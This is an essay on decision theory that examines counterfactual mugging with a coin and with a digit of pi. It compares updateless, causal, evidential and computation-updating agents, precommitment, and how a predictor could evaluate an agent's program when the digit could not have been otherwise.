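# Logical counterfactual mugging: how common it is, and whether precommitment can handle it

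## The game with a coin and the game with a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. A being that can predict behaviour tosses a coin. If the coin falls one way, the being asks the agent for a small sum of money. If it falls the other way, the being gives the agent a large sum, but only if the agent would have paid the small sum when asked. Logical counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even or odd. Whether the agent should pay is disputed in both games. The mathematical game adds a difficulty, because an agent can calculate a digit of pi itself.

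Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gave the coin game its usual form. (A reader there pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar puzzle in 2007, which he credited to someone named Korff.) The predictor, which Nesov and most later writers call Omega, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it predicts whether the agent would have paid on tails, and gives the agent $10,000 if so. It never lies, and its predictions are correct. The agent will never meet it again, so paying can't improve the agent's reputation or lead to a second round. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in practically all parallel worlds, to rule out the thought that a copy of the agent in one of them is collecting the prize.

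| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Agent that refuses when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that pays gets an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If the agent values every dollar equally, it is much better before the toss to be an agent that pays. Once the coin has come up tails, the agent is $100 better off refusing.

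Readers of the post argued both sides. One defender of paying imagined the predictor apologizing to you, saying it would have given you $10,000 but had simulated you and seen you refuse to pay. The defender argued that anyone who heard this would wish they were someone who pays, which means paying when asked. The reply was that the predictor would make this apology only if the coin had landed heads. Since it has already landed tails, paying now won't raise anyone's chance of getting $10,000.

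### Updating and updatelessness

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it learns something. Here the prior is one half for each side of the coin. When the predictor asks for money, the agent learns that the coin fell tails. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities that take this into account, which are 1 for tails and 0 for heads.

The two standard decision theories judge acts by the updated probabilities. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes their shared formula as

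EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, u(w) is the value the agent puts on a world, and cr(w : a) is its confidence in that world on the supposition that it does a. Evidential decision theory reads the supposition as news: how likely is w, given that I do a? Causal decision theory reads it as a question about what the act would bring about. That difference matters a great deal in some puzzles, but not here. Once the agent knows the coin fell tails, every world with heads in it has weight zero on either reading, and the formula gives −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Both kinds of agent refuse.

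Suppose the agent hears about the game a day early. In Nesov's example, it could sign a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if the predictor asks for $100 and it doesn't pay. On tails, the agent would then rather lose $100 than $1,000, so it will pay, and a predictor that examines it will see that it will. Signing is worth $4,950. The causal agent signs because its signature brings about the $10,000 on heads, and the evidential agent signs because signing makes the $10,000 more likely. An act like this, which fixes in advance what one will do later, is a precommitment. Both agents would therefore commit to a payment that, without the contract, they would see no reason to make once the coin had landed.

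This reversal isn't peculiar to Nesov's game. In Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box and leave $1,000 lying in another. The causal agent takes both boxes. Yet Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, points out that even a causal agent would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the predictor examined it. (The timing matters. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, Meacham notes, no promise can cause the money to be there, and the causal agent has no use for one.)

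When both boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees the million before choosing, evidential agents take both boxes, just as causal agents do. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) points out that both kinds of agent would still precommit to leaving the $1,000 if given notice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) puts the expected winnings of an agent that precommits in this way at $990,010 when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

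One could also build the promise into how the agent decides. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do for each thing the agent might learn, and the two worth comparing in the coin game are paying if asked and refusing if asked. An updateless agent ranks policies by its prior, picks the best, and follows it even after learning which side came up. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes updateless decision theory as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to do. Such an agent pays the $100 without a contract.

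Meacham arrived at something very similar from academic philosophy, under the name cohesive decision theory. His formula scores a whole policy CS instead of an act:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here ic and iu are the agent's initial confidence and initial values. If the agent initially assigns probability one half to each side of the coin, the policy of paying scores 4,950 and the policy of refusing scores 0, whatever the agent has since learned. The agent still responds to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different news. An updateless agent that learns it is raining takes an umbrella, but it does not use the news to re-rank its policies.

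Demski and Garrabrant also give a card game, without an eccentric benefactor, that they call equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card that is high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob can't see a hidden card but is good at reasoning about Alice. If she draws a low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. Hiding a low card corresponds to handing over the $100, because Alice gives up 25 cents in her actual situation for the sake of one she knows she is not in.

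### Which agent would keep its own rule

Meacham considers the complaint that an agent has no reason to care what looked reasonable before it knew the facts. He replies that this complaint is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means whatever maximizes expected utility by one's current beliefs, the complaint assumes the theory under dispute. I think he's right, but defenders of paying would also beg the question if they simply assumed that the earlier estimate counts.

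A different test of a decision rule is whether it is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using it would not choose to replace it. Meacham uses the closely related term "self-recommending". He does not count it against a rule if an agent restricts its future choices because it expects to forget something, to want different things next year, or to break the rule out of weakness.

The causal agent in the coin game has no such excuse. It remembers everything, wants money throughout and follows its rule perfectly, yet before the toss it values its own future conduct at $0 and a payer's at $4,950. It would swap its rule for another if it could. Yudkowsky argues that causal and evidential agents able to modify themselves would do this on a large class of problems. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies the general question of which properties of an agent persist when it can change itself,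 which he calls "tiling", and examines several versions of updateless decision theory.

All of this depends on the prior, which needs more justification than it seems to. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises the question of where the two probabilities of one half come from. The coin has already landed by the time the agent hears of the game, so a probability of one half describes a state of ignorance the agent may never have been in while thinking about the game. Meacham prefers to use the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all.

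The prior also has to cover how likely one is to meet each kind of predictor. One reader of Nesov's post proposed a rival that gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay the original predictor. If p is the chance of meeting the rival instead, a payer expects $4,950 × (1 − p) and a refuser expects $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about one third. That doesn't worry me much for the coin game, because nobody has offered a reason to think the rival is nearly that common. But it does show that "what my earlier self would have wanted" is only as definite as my earlier self's beliefs.

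### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, use the question of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd to introduce uncertainty about the implications of what one already believes. (A googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.) The definition of pi determines the digit, so someone who knows the definition needs only more calculation, not more evidence from the world. Until they have done the calculation, one half seems the sensible probability.

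Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, it assumes logical omniscience. It assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that fully obeyed the theory would already be certain of the digit. Real agents have limited time and memory, so they are uncertain about many things that follow from what they know.

Nesov added this kind of uncertainty to his game a few months after the original post, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over $100 for an even digit.

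Nesov wanted to challenge the intuition that the two games differ because a coin could have landed either way and a digit of pi could not. He suggests treating the position of the digit as the thing drawn at random. The 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so a predictor that picks between those two positions by chance has in effect tossed a coin. The analogy requires that the predictor did not choose the position because its digit is even. A reader worried that a predictor who knows pi could reliably extract money from payers, and the reply was that the predictor's decision to play does not depend on the digit. Without that condition, the agent would have no reason to use a probability of one half.

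The predictor has to work out what the agent would do if an odd digit were even, which is harder to make sense of than a coin landing on its other side. For now, we assume that it can.

### When the agent can do the arithmetic

An agent that is updateless about what it sees and hears pays in the coin game. Whether the digit of pi poses a new problem for it depends on when it can compute the digit.

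Suppose the agent can never compute the digit itself. When the predictor announces that the digit is even, the agent treats this as an observation, just like the announcement that a coin came up tails. It still ranks the two policies using a probability of one half for even and one half for odd, because nothing it has computed contradicts that estimate. The policy of paying still has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays.

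Now suppose the agent knew from the start that the digit is even. By its own estimate, paying was always worth −$100, so an earlier version of it would have declined to sign Nesov's contract. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a post from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that a "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit should pay, while a "smart" one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. Each agent does what its earlier self would have chosen.

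The difficulty arises when the agent can't compute the digit while it is choosing its policy but can by the time the predictor asks. For example, it might choose its policy on Monday, then get a fast computer on Tuesday, before the predictor visits. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes a set-up of this kind, based on a problem by Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory. On Monday, choosing to be a payer amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which is a very good bet at even chances. On Tuesday the agent has a proof that the digit is even, so paying now looks like giving up $100 because of a mathematical fact that could never have been otherwise.

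Monday's agent wants Tuesday's agent to pay, but Tuesday's agent refuses if it acts on everything it has computed. Being updateless about the predictor's announcement doesn't help, because the agent has checked the digit itself. So the conflict that updatelessness removed from the coin game returns, even though the agent was designed to avoid it. The 2013 notes reach the same conclusion by supposing that the agent that can't compute the digit writes the one that can, and would write one that pays.

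Oddly, the agent estimates on Monday that having the computer will make it poorer. Without the computer, it would pay on Tuesday, and on Monday it values doing so at $4,950. With the computer and the habit of acting on its output, the estimate drops to zero. *Functional Decision Theory* calls it a commonplace of economics that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to leave it worse off, yet this agent expects to lose money by learning the result of its own arithmetic.

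An agent that pays in the mugging can still calculate the digit. If someone offers an ordinary bet on the digit, with no prediction involved, the agent should calculate it first and bet on the right side. The goal in the 2013 notes is a decision theory that computes the digit for an ordinary bet and still pays in the mugging. Such an agent only refuses to use the digit to back out of a policy that it, or whoever built it, chose without knowing the digit.

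One commenter on the 2012 post leaned towards not paying, arguing that an ordinary observation shows an agent where it is among a fixed collection of possible worlds, while a mathematical discovery changes its view of the collection itself. On that view, the case for ignoring observations doesn't carry over to proofs.

If refusing on Tuesday counts against the agent by Monday's estimate, the seriousness of the problem depends partly on how often such situations arise. They require a fact that the agent cannot determine when it settles its policy but can determine when it has to act. They also require someone whose treatment of the agent depends on what it would have done had the fact been otherwise. If such situations are very rare, a rule that handles them badly might still be a good rule to follow.

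It also depends on whether the agent can protect itself by binding itself on Monday. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that when a rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the fault lies in that inability rather than in the rule. Meacham rejects this because a situation in which agents can bind themselves is a different situation. The objection has less force for an agent that can bind itself on Monday, but that agent would have to foresee the game while it still couldn't compute the digit. Nesov ruled out such foresight in the original game, where the agent learns of the offer only after the coin has landed.

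## What the predictor computes when the digit could not have been different

In the game with a coin, the predictor's task is clear. The agent is a program that takes the predictor's announcement as input. When the coin lands heads, the predictor runs that program on the input "tails" and checks whether it pays $100. The predictor can do this even though the coin didn't land tails, because the program can be run on either input.

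Suppose the agent calculates the digit itself instead of receiving it as an input, and the digit is odd. To decide whether to give the reward, the predictor must determine whether the agent would pay if the digit were even. But if it simply runs the agent, the agent will find that the digit is odd and act on that, so the run doesn't show what it would do in the even case. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concluded that the game is not well defined. Nobody can say what you would have done after verifying that the digit was even, because verifying it would have shown you that it was odd. The person who replied agreed and added that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it.

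### Surgery on the program

Nesov had already proposed an answer in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. He considers the 10,001st digit, which is 5, so the predictor owes a reward to any agent that would pay on an even digit. Take an agent that does the reverse and pays only on odd digits. Let Pi(n) be a routine that calculates the nth digit of pi, and let Is_Odd report whether a number is odd. The agent's program is:

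`if(Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100");`

With n = 10001, Pi(n) returns 5, Is_Odd(5) returns true, and the program hands over $100. A predictor that ran the program unchanged would mistake this agent for one that deserves the reward. Nesov's predictor therefore operates on the program first. It removes the whole expression Is_Odd(Pi(n)) and puts in the value that the expression does not have:

`if(false) then Give("$100");`

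This program never pays, so the agent gets no reward. If the original condition had been "not odd", the altered program would have paid and the agent would have received $10,000.

Nesov points out that the coin game needs the same operation, except that there the predictor replaces a variable called Coin. He also stresses that the replacement creates no contradiction. The predictor writes 7 where the program used to call Pi(10000), without changing the value of Pi(10000) itself, and the result is an ordinary program that differs from the original in one place.

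The hard part is finding what to replace in the agent's program. The coin enters the program at one labelled point, but the parity of a digit may not appear as an expression at all. The agent could work it out in scrambled machine code over thousands of steps. Nesov answers that the meaning of the question determines what to replace. When the two parties talk about the digit being even, they mean whatever the agent uses to work that out. This answer specifies what the predictor should look for, but not how to find it or what to do if the agent has a second way of calculating the digit.

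Wei Dai, commenting on the post, suggested how an agent could make sense of paying without supposing that arithmetic might have gone differently. An agent that calculates "even" could be the original program, in which case the digit is even, or it could be the altered copy that the predictor runs to decide about the reward, in which case the digit is odd. The copy loses no real money by paying, and its payment earns $10,000 for the original program. If the agent can't tell which it is, it should act as if it doesn't know the digit, and pay. It is then uncertain about its own source code, and can still believe that the digit could not have been different. The suggestion works only if the agent can't detect the alteration.

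### Telling the agent the digit

The predictor could avoid surgery by treating the digit like a coin flip. It tells the agent "the digit is even", whether or not that's true, and sees what the agent does. Dai agreed that this version has an objective answer, because the predictor only has to run the agent's program on a given input. The input is a string of characters, so the program can process it even if the situation it describes is impossible.

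A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma uses this idea. The predictor tells the agent the digit's parity and asks for $100 whichever it is. It then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on hearing the opposite parity. An agent that always pays finishes with $9,900 whatever the digit is, while one that never pays finishes with nothing. An agent can therefore prefer to pay without caring about an impossible world. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls such cases "all-upside", as opposed to "mixed-upside" cases such as the mugging, where ignoring what one has learned brings a gain or a loss depending on how the fact came out. The post recommends updatelessness in all-upside cases, but tentatively suggests that it may not work in mixed-upside cases under logical uncertainty.

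In the mugging itself, telling the simulated agent that the digit is even works as intended only if the agent believes the announcement. An agent that can calculate the digit during the conversation could adopt the rule "pay only if the announcement is false". When the digit is odd, the simulated agent hears "even", calculates the digit, realizes from the false announcement that it must be inside a prediction, and pays. The predictor concludes that the agent would pay. When the digit is even, the agent finds that the announcement is true and keeps its money.

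| | Digit odd | Digit even | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays whenever asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Agent that refuses whenever asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent that checks, and pays only if the announcement is false | +$10,000 | $0 | +$5,000 |

The third agent acts on everything it computes and beats the payer by $50. So the predictor can't reproduce the troublesome case, in which the agent already has a proof that the digit is even, just by telling the agent the digit. It would have to falsify the proof as well. That is easy if the agent reads the digit off a desk calculator, since the display is just another input. If the agent does the sum in its own head, the predictor must again resort to surgery.

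### Taking the shorter proof

Another proposal is to keep the program unchanged and work out what follows from the false assumption. In ordinary logic, a false premise implies any conclusion, so if the millionth digit of pi is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both theorems. One rule for choosing between them, from the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is to believe the one with the shorter proof.

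For an agent that pays on even digits, the first theorem, that it pays if the digit is even, has a short proof: assuming the digit is even, the program leads to the line that pays. Proving the second theorem, that it refuses if the digit is even, requires calculating a million digits, showing that the last is odd, and using the contradiction with the assumption. As long as refuting the assumption takes much longer than following the program, only one action can have a short proof. If two different actions each had one, combining the proofs would give a short proof that the digit is not even.

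The rule also covers calculations that a surgeon might miss. If there is a short general proof that some routine calculates pi correctly, then assuming the digit is even implies, in a few more lines, that the routine will output an even digit. This holds whether the routine is in the agent's head or in a calculator on the desk. But the rule would not cover a routine so scrambled that it has no short proof of correctness.

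*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* turned to proof length after another idea failed. The earlier idea scored each complete theory by how many tests of consistency it passes, and counted B as a consequence of A if the best theory containing both scores as well as the best theory containing A. This definition fails for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Those axioms can't prove their own consistency, so adding either the claim that they are consistent or the claim that they aren't creates no contradiction. The definition therefore counts both claims as consequences of the axioms.

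The replacement generates proofs at random, with a probability that depends on length, and discards the invalid ones. Each valid proof of "X implies Y" counts as an arrow from X to Y. The probability of Y given X is then the share of arrows from X that end at Y, out of those that end at one of the answers under consideration. If the competing answers have single proofs of lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, and P(L) is the weight of a proof of length L, the first answer gets

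P(L₁) / (P(L₁) + P(L₂) + …)

If each extra symbol halves the weight, a direct proof of 100 symbols outweighs a roundabout one of 1,000 by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰. The method also works inside an inconsistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic plus the statement that the billionth digit of pi is even. The notes combine several such theories into a prior over mathematical possibilities, and claim that an agent with a suitable prior of this kind pays in the mugging.

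If the parity of the digit has a very short proof, refuting the assumption is as quick as following the program, and the agent may lose the reward because of a fact about pi that it had no control over. One reply was that such a digit is a poor substitute for a coin flip, since an agent that can see the answer from the start has no reason to commit to paying.

A more serious difficulty involves Scott Garrabrant's general conjecture that a short proof of "X implies Y" makes Y a genuine consequence of X, provided that any refutation of X is much longer. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 would yield 10.

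Peano arithmetic is consistent, as far as anyone knows, so action 1 would have yielded 10. Yet there is a short proof that it would have yielded 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then it has found a proof that action 1 yields 10.
2. Peano arithmetic can confirm that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. It therefore proves that the agent gets 10, which happens only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. So it proves its own consistency.
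4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do that only if it is inconsistent. In that case action 1 yields 0.

The counterexample post also describes a version in which the agent stops searching for proofs at some maximum length. The proof that action 1 yields 0 stays short as the maximum grows. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than the maximum, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. Raising the maximum can therefore make the difference in length between the two proofs arbitrarily large, and the shorter proof still gives the wrong answer.

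Attempts to save the idea have had mixed results. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new conjecture based on a distance between statements, but it now opens with a note that this conjecture also fails. *Counterfactual Induction* does get definite answers about impossible cases from proof length, but it has to replace ordinary probabilities with a generalized kind.

The counterexample depends on an agent that looks for proofs about itself. A program that only branches on a digit of pi does not do this, and for that program the shorter proof may well give the expected answer. Even then, the length of a proof depends on the axioms. Adding "the millionth digit of pi is odd" as an axiom shortens the roundabout proof to a line or two. A predictor that uses this rule must first fix its axioms, and two predictors with different axioms can disagree about the same agent.

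### Whether there is a fact to predict

Dai's main objection to Nesov was that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the 10,001st digit of pi were even. The predictor's answer is more or less arbitrary and depends on its own code. If you knew that code, and the reward were large enough, you would rewrite your program so that the predictor's calculation came out in your favour. For example, one predictor might replace only the literal text Is_Odd(Pi(n)), so you would write the expression the way that predictor required. For any decision algorithm, some predictor would make the agent running it want a different algorithm. Dai concluded that if problems like this count, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent.

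This bears on the main complaint against the agent that acts on everything it computes, which was that its earlier self would want to replace it. If every agent fails that test in some version of the game, failing it doesn't count against this agent in particular. Dai's conclusion doesn't cover the coin version, though, or the version in which the predictor merely tells the agent the digit, since he accepts that both have objective answers.

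Another exchange under the same post shows how the arbitrariness arises. A reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone multiplying in decimal gets 8 in the units column instead of 9, and answers 38. But a machine that multiplies in binary by shifting and adding never multiplies 3 by 3, so it still answers 39. Nesov responded by asking "Which 3*3?", since the change has to apply at a particular place in a particular system. That approach is sensible for one calculator, but it also supports Dai, because two calculators that agree on every real multiplication give different answers when 3 × 3 is supposed to be 8.

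Nesov replied to Dai that some facts are easier to isolate than others. A coin's result reaches the agent through an observation, so one can identify where it enters. A digit of pi is one step harder to isolate, but it is independent of most of what the agent knows, and everything the agent believes about it comes from a single procedure. Whether 1 is even bears on far more of what the agent knows. Nesov granted that the surgery would be hard and not at all intuitive in that case, but he still expected the idea to extend to it.

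A predictor can easily take a program that begins `if(Is_Odd(1))` and write `if(false)` instead. This edit is no harder than the one for pi. It is harder to justify the claim that the edited program shows what the agent would do *if 1 were even*, because an agent uses the oddness of 1 whenever it tests the parity of any other number, and probably whenever it counts. If the predictor changes only that one line, the agent still treats 1 as odd everywhere else, but if it changes every use, there may be no working program left to run.

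Nesov is right that a distant digit of pi is much easier to isolate than the parity of 1. But the difference is one of degree, and it depends on how the agent stores and uses what it knows. If the agent has one routine for computing pi, there is an obvious place for the predictor to intervene, but if the agent has five routines that check each other, the case is closer to supposing that 1 is even. Nesov himself acknowledged that a lot depends on how the predictor interprets the question.

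### An agent that is very hard to fool

The strongest case for calling the game unfair uses an agent with a vast number of such routines. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It works like a betting market whose prices serve as the probabilities. The traders are fast programs, each with its own betting rule, and those that bet well gain more influence over the prices. Normally a separate process supplies the market with theorems, but a universal inductor is a logical inductor that receives none. It begins with some probability on every pattern a program could produce and learns by conditioning on what it sees.

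Suppose an agent with the beliefs that a universal inductor reaches in the long run sees the opening digits of pi in binary. It must choose a policy for a mugging over a digit much further along. If that digit has one value, the predictor gives a payer $2. If it has the other value, the predictor asks for $1. Write q for the agent's probability that the digit has the rewarding value. The policy of paying is then worth

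2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

so the agent should pay if q is above one third. At even odds, paying is worth 50 cents.

But after enough digits, the agent is nearly certain of the distant one, because a short program generates all of pi, whereas a sequence that matches pi for a long stretch and then departs from it takes a longer description. If the true digit has the rewarding value, q is close to 1 and committing to pay is worth nearly $2. The agent commits, confident that it will never be asked to pay, and collects the reward. If only a false digit would bring the reward, q is close to 0 and committing is worth nearly −$1. The agent then refuses to give up $1 for a reward that exists only in an impossible world.

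It is hard to construct an unreal case in which a universal inductor calculates a different digit and detects nothing wrong, because its traders use so many methods. Some calculate pi by familiar methods and others by methods nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, some estimate the digits by random sampling, and some check themselves constantly and report an error if anyone has tampered with them. To make all their results agree with the changed digit, the predictor would have to falsify everything connected with that digit, then everything connected with that, and so on through the rest of mathematics.

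The predictor could alter only the most obvious calculations of pi. It would then be predicting how the agent would behave if only some of its beliefs about pi were false. An agent that knew which calculations would be altered could rewrite itself to pay when it noticed the alterations and refuse otherwise, much like the agent that pays only when it catches a lie. This works only if the predictor simulates the agent as it is *after* the rewriting. It fails if the predictor reasons that, had the digit been different, the agent would have seen this beforehand and rewritten itself to refuse.

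The predictor can treat two inductors differently because of how they calculate pi, even if they have the same goals and are both right about the digit. Suppose most of the influence in the first inductor belongs to traders that calculate pi in some obscure way that the surgery misses, while in the second it belongs to traders that the surgery alters. The true digit is 1, and the predictor gives the reward on 1 and asks for money on 0. It simulates both agents in the case where the digit is 0. The first still believes that the digit is 1, realizes that it must be in a simulation, and pays. The second believes that the digit is 0 and refuses. In the real world, the first agent therefore gets the reward and the second gets nothing.

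That looks unfair, since a test of decisions shouldn't depend on the private details of a calculation. It's less clear that logical counterfactual mugging is unfair in general. The universal inductor already knows the digit when it chooses its policy. It is uncertain about which pattern or mathematical theory it is dealing with, not about the result of a calculation it hasn't run yet. So we can infer little from its success at $2 and $1 about an agent that is at even odds on Monday and has the answer on Tuesday.

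Both inductors are also effectively refusers, because each pays only when it believes that the money isn't real. By contrast, all three methods predict payment from an agent that pays whenever asked and never consults the digit. Surgery can't change what this agent does, because its decision contains no calculation of pi to replace. It pays if the predictor tells it the digit, and there is a very short proof that it pays if the digit is even. The choice of method therefore doesn't affect whether it gets its reward. The methods give different results only for agents whose payment depends on the digit. For those agents, the choice can determine how much they lose by acting on their computations, though an agent that hides its computations well may lose nothing.

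The argument for unfairness ends with the suggestion that these problems are about controlling the computation the predictor runs rather than caring about impossible worlds. A further suggestion, illustrated by an example with an extra bit, is that an agent should first learn whatever the predictor will hold fixed. The point about controlling the computation seems right, and one can accept it without rejecting the game as unfair.

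### What the game has to specify

Some versions involve no impossible case. Suppose that at first nobody, including the predictor, can learn anything about the parity of a certain digit, and that later everyone can calculate it. While still ignorant, the predictor estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 later if the digit turns out to be odd. Once everyone has calculated the digit, the agent can choose to pay $1 if it is odd, and receives $10 with the probability estimated earlier if it is even. An agent that is sure to pay expects 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. An agent that acts on its calculation will refuse to pay, so a good predictor's estimate will be near zero and the agent expects almost nothing. The predictor only has to make an ordinary forecast before it knows the digit, without altering a program or lying.

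The card game between Alice and Bob can be set up similarly. If a pseudorandom generator that neither of them can predict deals Alice's card, which card she gets is a mathematical fact, but Bob still only has to think about which cards Alice would show.

If the predictor does know the digit, a statement of the game has to explain how it computes what the agent would do if the digit were different. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* handles a related problem by making the predictor much more powerful than the agent but ignorant of one random bit that the agent knows. The predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if the agent received a false value of that bit. The false value therefore replaces a specific input to the agent, whereas Nesov did not specify where the predictor would substitute a false digit of pi. A version of the game that uses surgery has to specify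 which calculations the predictor changes, and a version that uses proofs has to specify the axioms.

The problem statement must also specify when the predictor examines the agent, what the agent knows when it settles its policy, and what it can calculate by the time it has to act. At the start, the agent must understand the game but not know the digit. *Two Types of Updatelessness* warns that an agent that ignores too much of its own reasoning loses track of the problem's structure and does "some random thing".

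Finally, even when the predictor's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit, one half isn't always the right probability. Suppose the predictor looks at the first digit of 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), a number with nearly twenty thousand digits. If the digit is even, it asks for $10, and if the digit is odd, it gives $9 to an agent that would have paid. The digit is 2. But leading digits of such numbers tend to be small, and by Benford's law the probability of an even one is only 39.11%. Before doing the calculation, an agent that uses this figure values the policy of paying at about $1.57, while an agent that assumes a probability of one half values it at −$0.50 and would have no reason to bind itself to pay.

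## The agent that acts on what it computes but not on what it observes

In a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a LessWrong reader argued that an agent should act on everything it computes but stay updateless about everything it observes. Such an agent pays after losing a coin toss but refuses once it has itself calculated the digit. The reader admitted that this agent does poorly in a world full of logical counterfactual muggings, and was willing to accept the loss.

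The definition needs a prior over universes and a channel through which observations reach the agent. The agent is updateless with respect to that prior, but it takes account of every calculation it performs internally. One can write the score it gives a policy π as

Score(π) = Σ P(u) × V_C(u, π)

where the sum runs over universes u, P(u) is the prior weight of a universe, and C stands for all the calculations the agent has done so far. V_C(u, π) is the agent's estimate, in the light of those calculations, of how well things turn out in u if it follows π. Observations appear nowhere in the formula. They only tell the agent which part of its chosen policy to carry out. A new calculation can change V_C, and so can change which policy scores highest.

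A logically updateless agent keeps using its estimates from an early stage of its thinking. A fully updating agent lets its observations change both the weights and the estimates.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows why an observation does not change the ranking. Dai writes the coin game as a short program that takes the result of the toss as its input. If the agent has lost, the program runs the agent's procedure, S, on that result and deducts $100 if S's output is to pay. If the agent has won, the program calls a function that predicts what S would have output after a loss. Each case has a prior weight of one half.

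When S receives the losing news, it can tell that the program for the winning case never sends it that news directly. But Dai's agent may ignore a program only if the program's result also doesn't depend on S's output. The winning program's result does depend on S's output, through the prediction, so that program stays in the sum and the agent pays.

If a digit of pi replaces the coin, the agent weighs two branches of one program instead of two programs, because every universe in the prior contains the same pi. The agent's 50/50 odds are now a guess, held in V_C, about which branch runs. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, it knows that the rewarding branch never runs. The value of paying drops from $4,950 to −$100, so the agent refuses to pay.

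| Situation | Computation-updating agent | Logically updateless agent | Fully updating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the million in view | Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves the $1,000 | Takes both boxes |
| Coin mugging, after hearing "tails" | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Digit mugging, after hearing "even", with no way to check | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Digit mugging, after calculating that the digit is even | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

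In the first row, the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. A policy of leaving the $1,000 is therefore worth $1,000,000, while a policy of taking everything is worth only $1,000 because the agent finds the large box empty. Seeing the million is an observation, so it doesn't change what either updateless agent does.

Not everyone would count that row in their favour. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it "insane" to recommend leaving the $1,000 in plain view. Someone who agrees with him will prefer the right-hand column in every row and will not need the distinction between computing and observing. A defender of the computation-updating agent wants the updateless answer in the first three rows and objects only to the last.

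That last row also makes the logically updateless agent look strange. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that reflective consistency forces an agent to keep an unchanging "logical prior". The agent would then keep paying even once the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

### Whether thinking can hurt the agent

The defender claimed that the agent that updates on what it computes never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and that it still cooperates in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in the real world.

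A puzzle known as Parfit's hitchhiker illustrates the second, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine that arithmetic is different. A driver finds the agent stranded in the desert and offers a lift, but only if the driver expects the agent to pay on reaching town. A fully updating agent that is already safe in town sees nothing to gain by paying, so a driver who can tell this leaves it in the desert. The computation-updating agent treats its arrival in town as an observation and doesn't act on it, so it pays, and therefore gets the lift.

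The first advantage is weaker than it sounds. On Monday, the agent in the digit mugging expects to lose $4,950 by running its fast computer, so it should leave the computer off and would pay up to that amount to have someone take it away.

The remaining advantage is conditional. As long as nobody's treatment of the agent depends on what it would have done if a calculation had come out differently, more thinking can only improve its choices on average.

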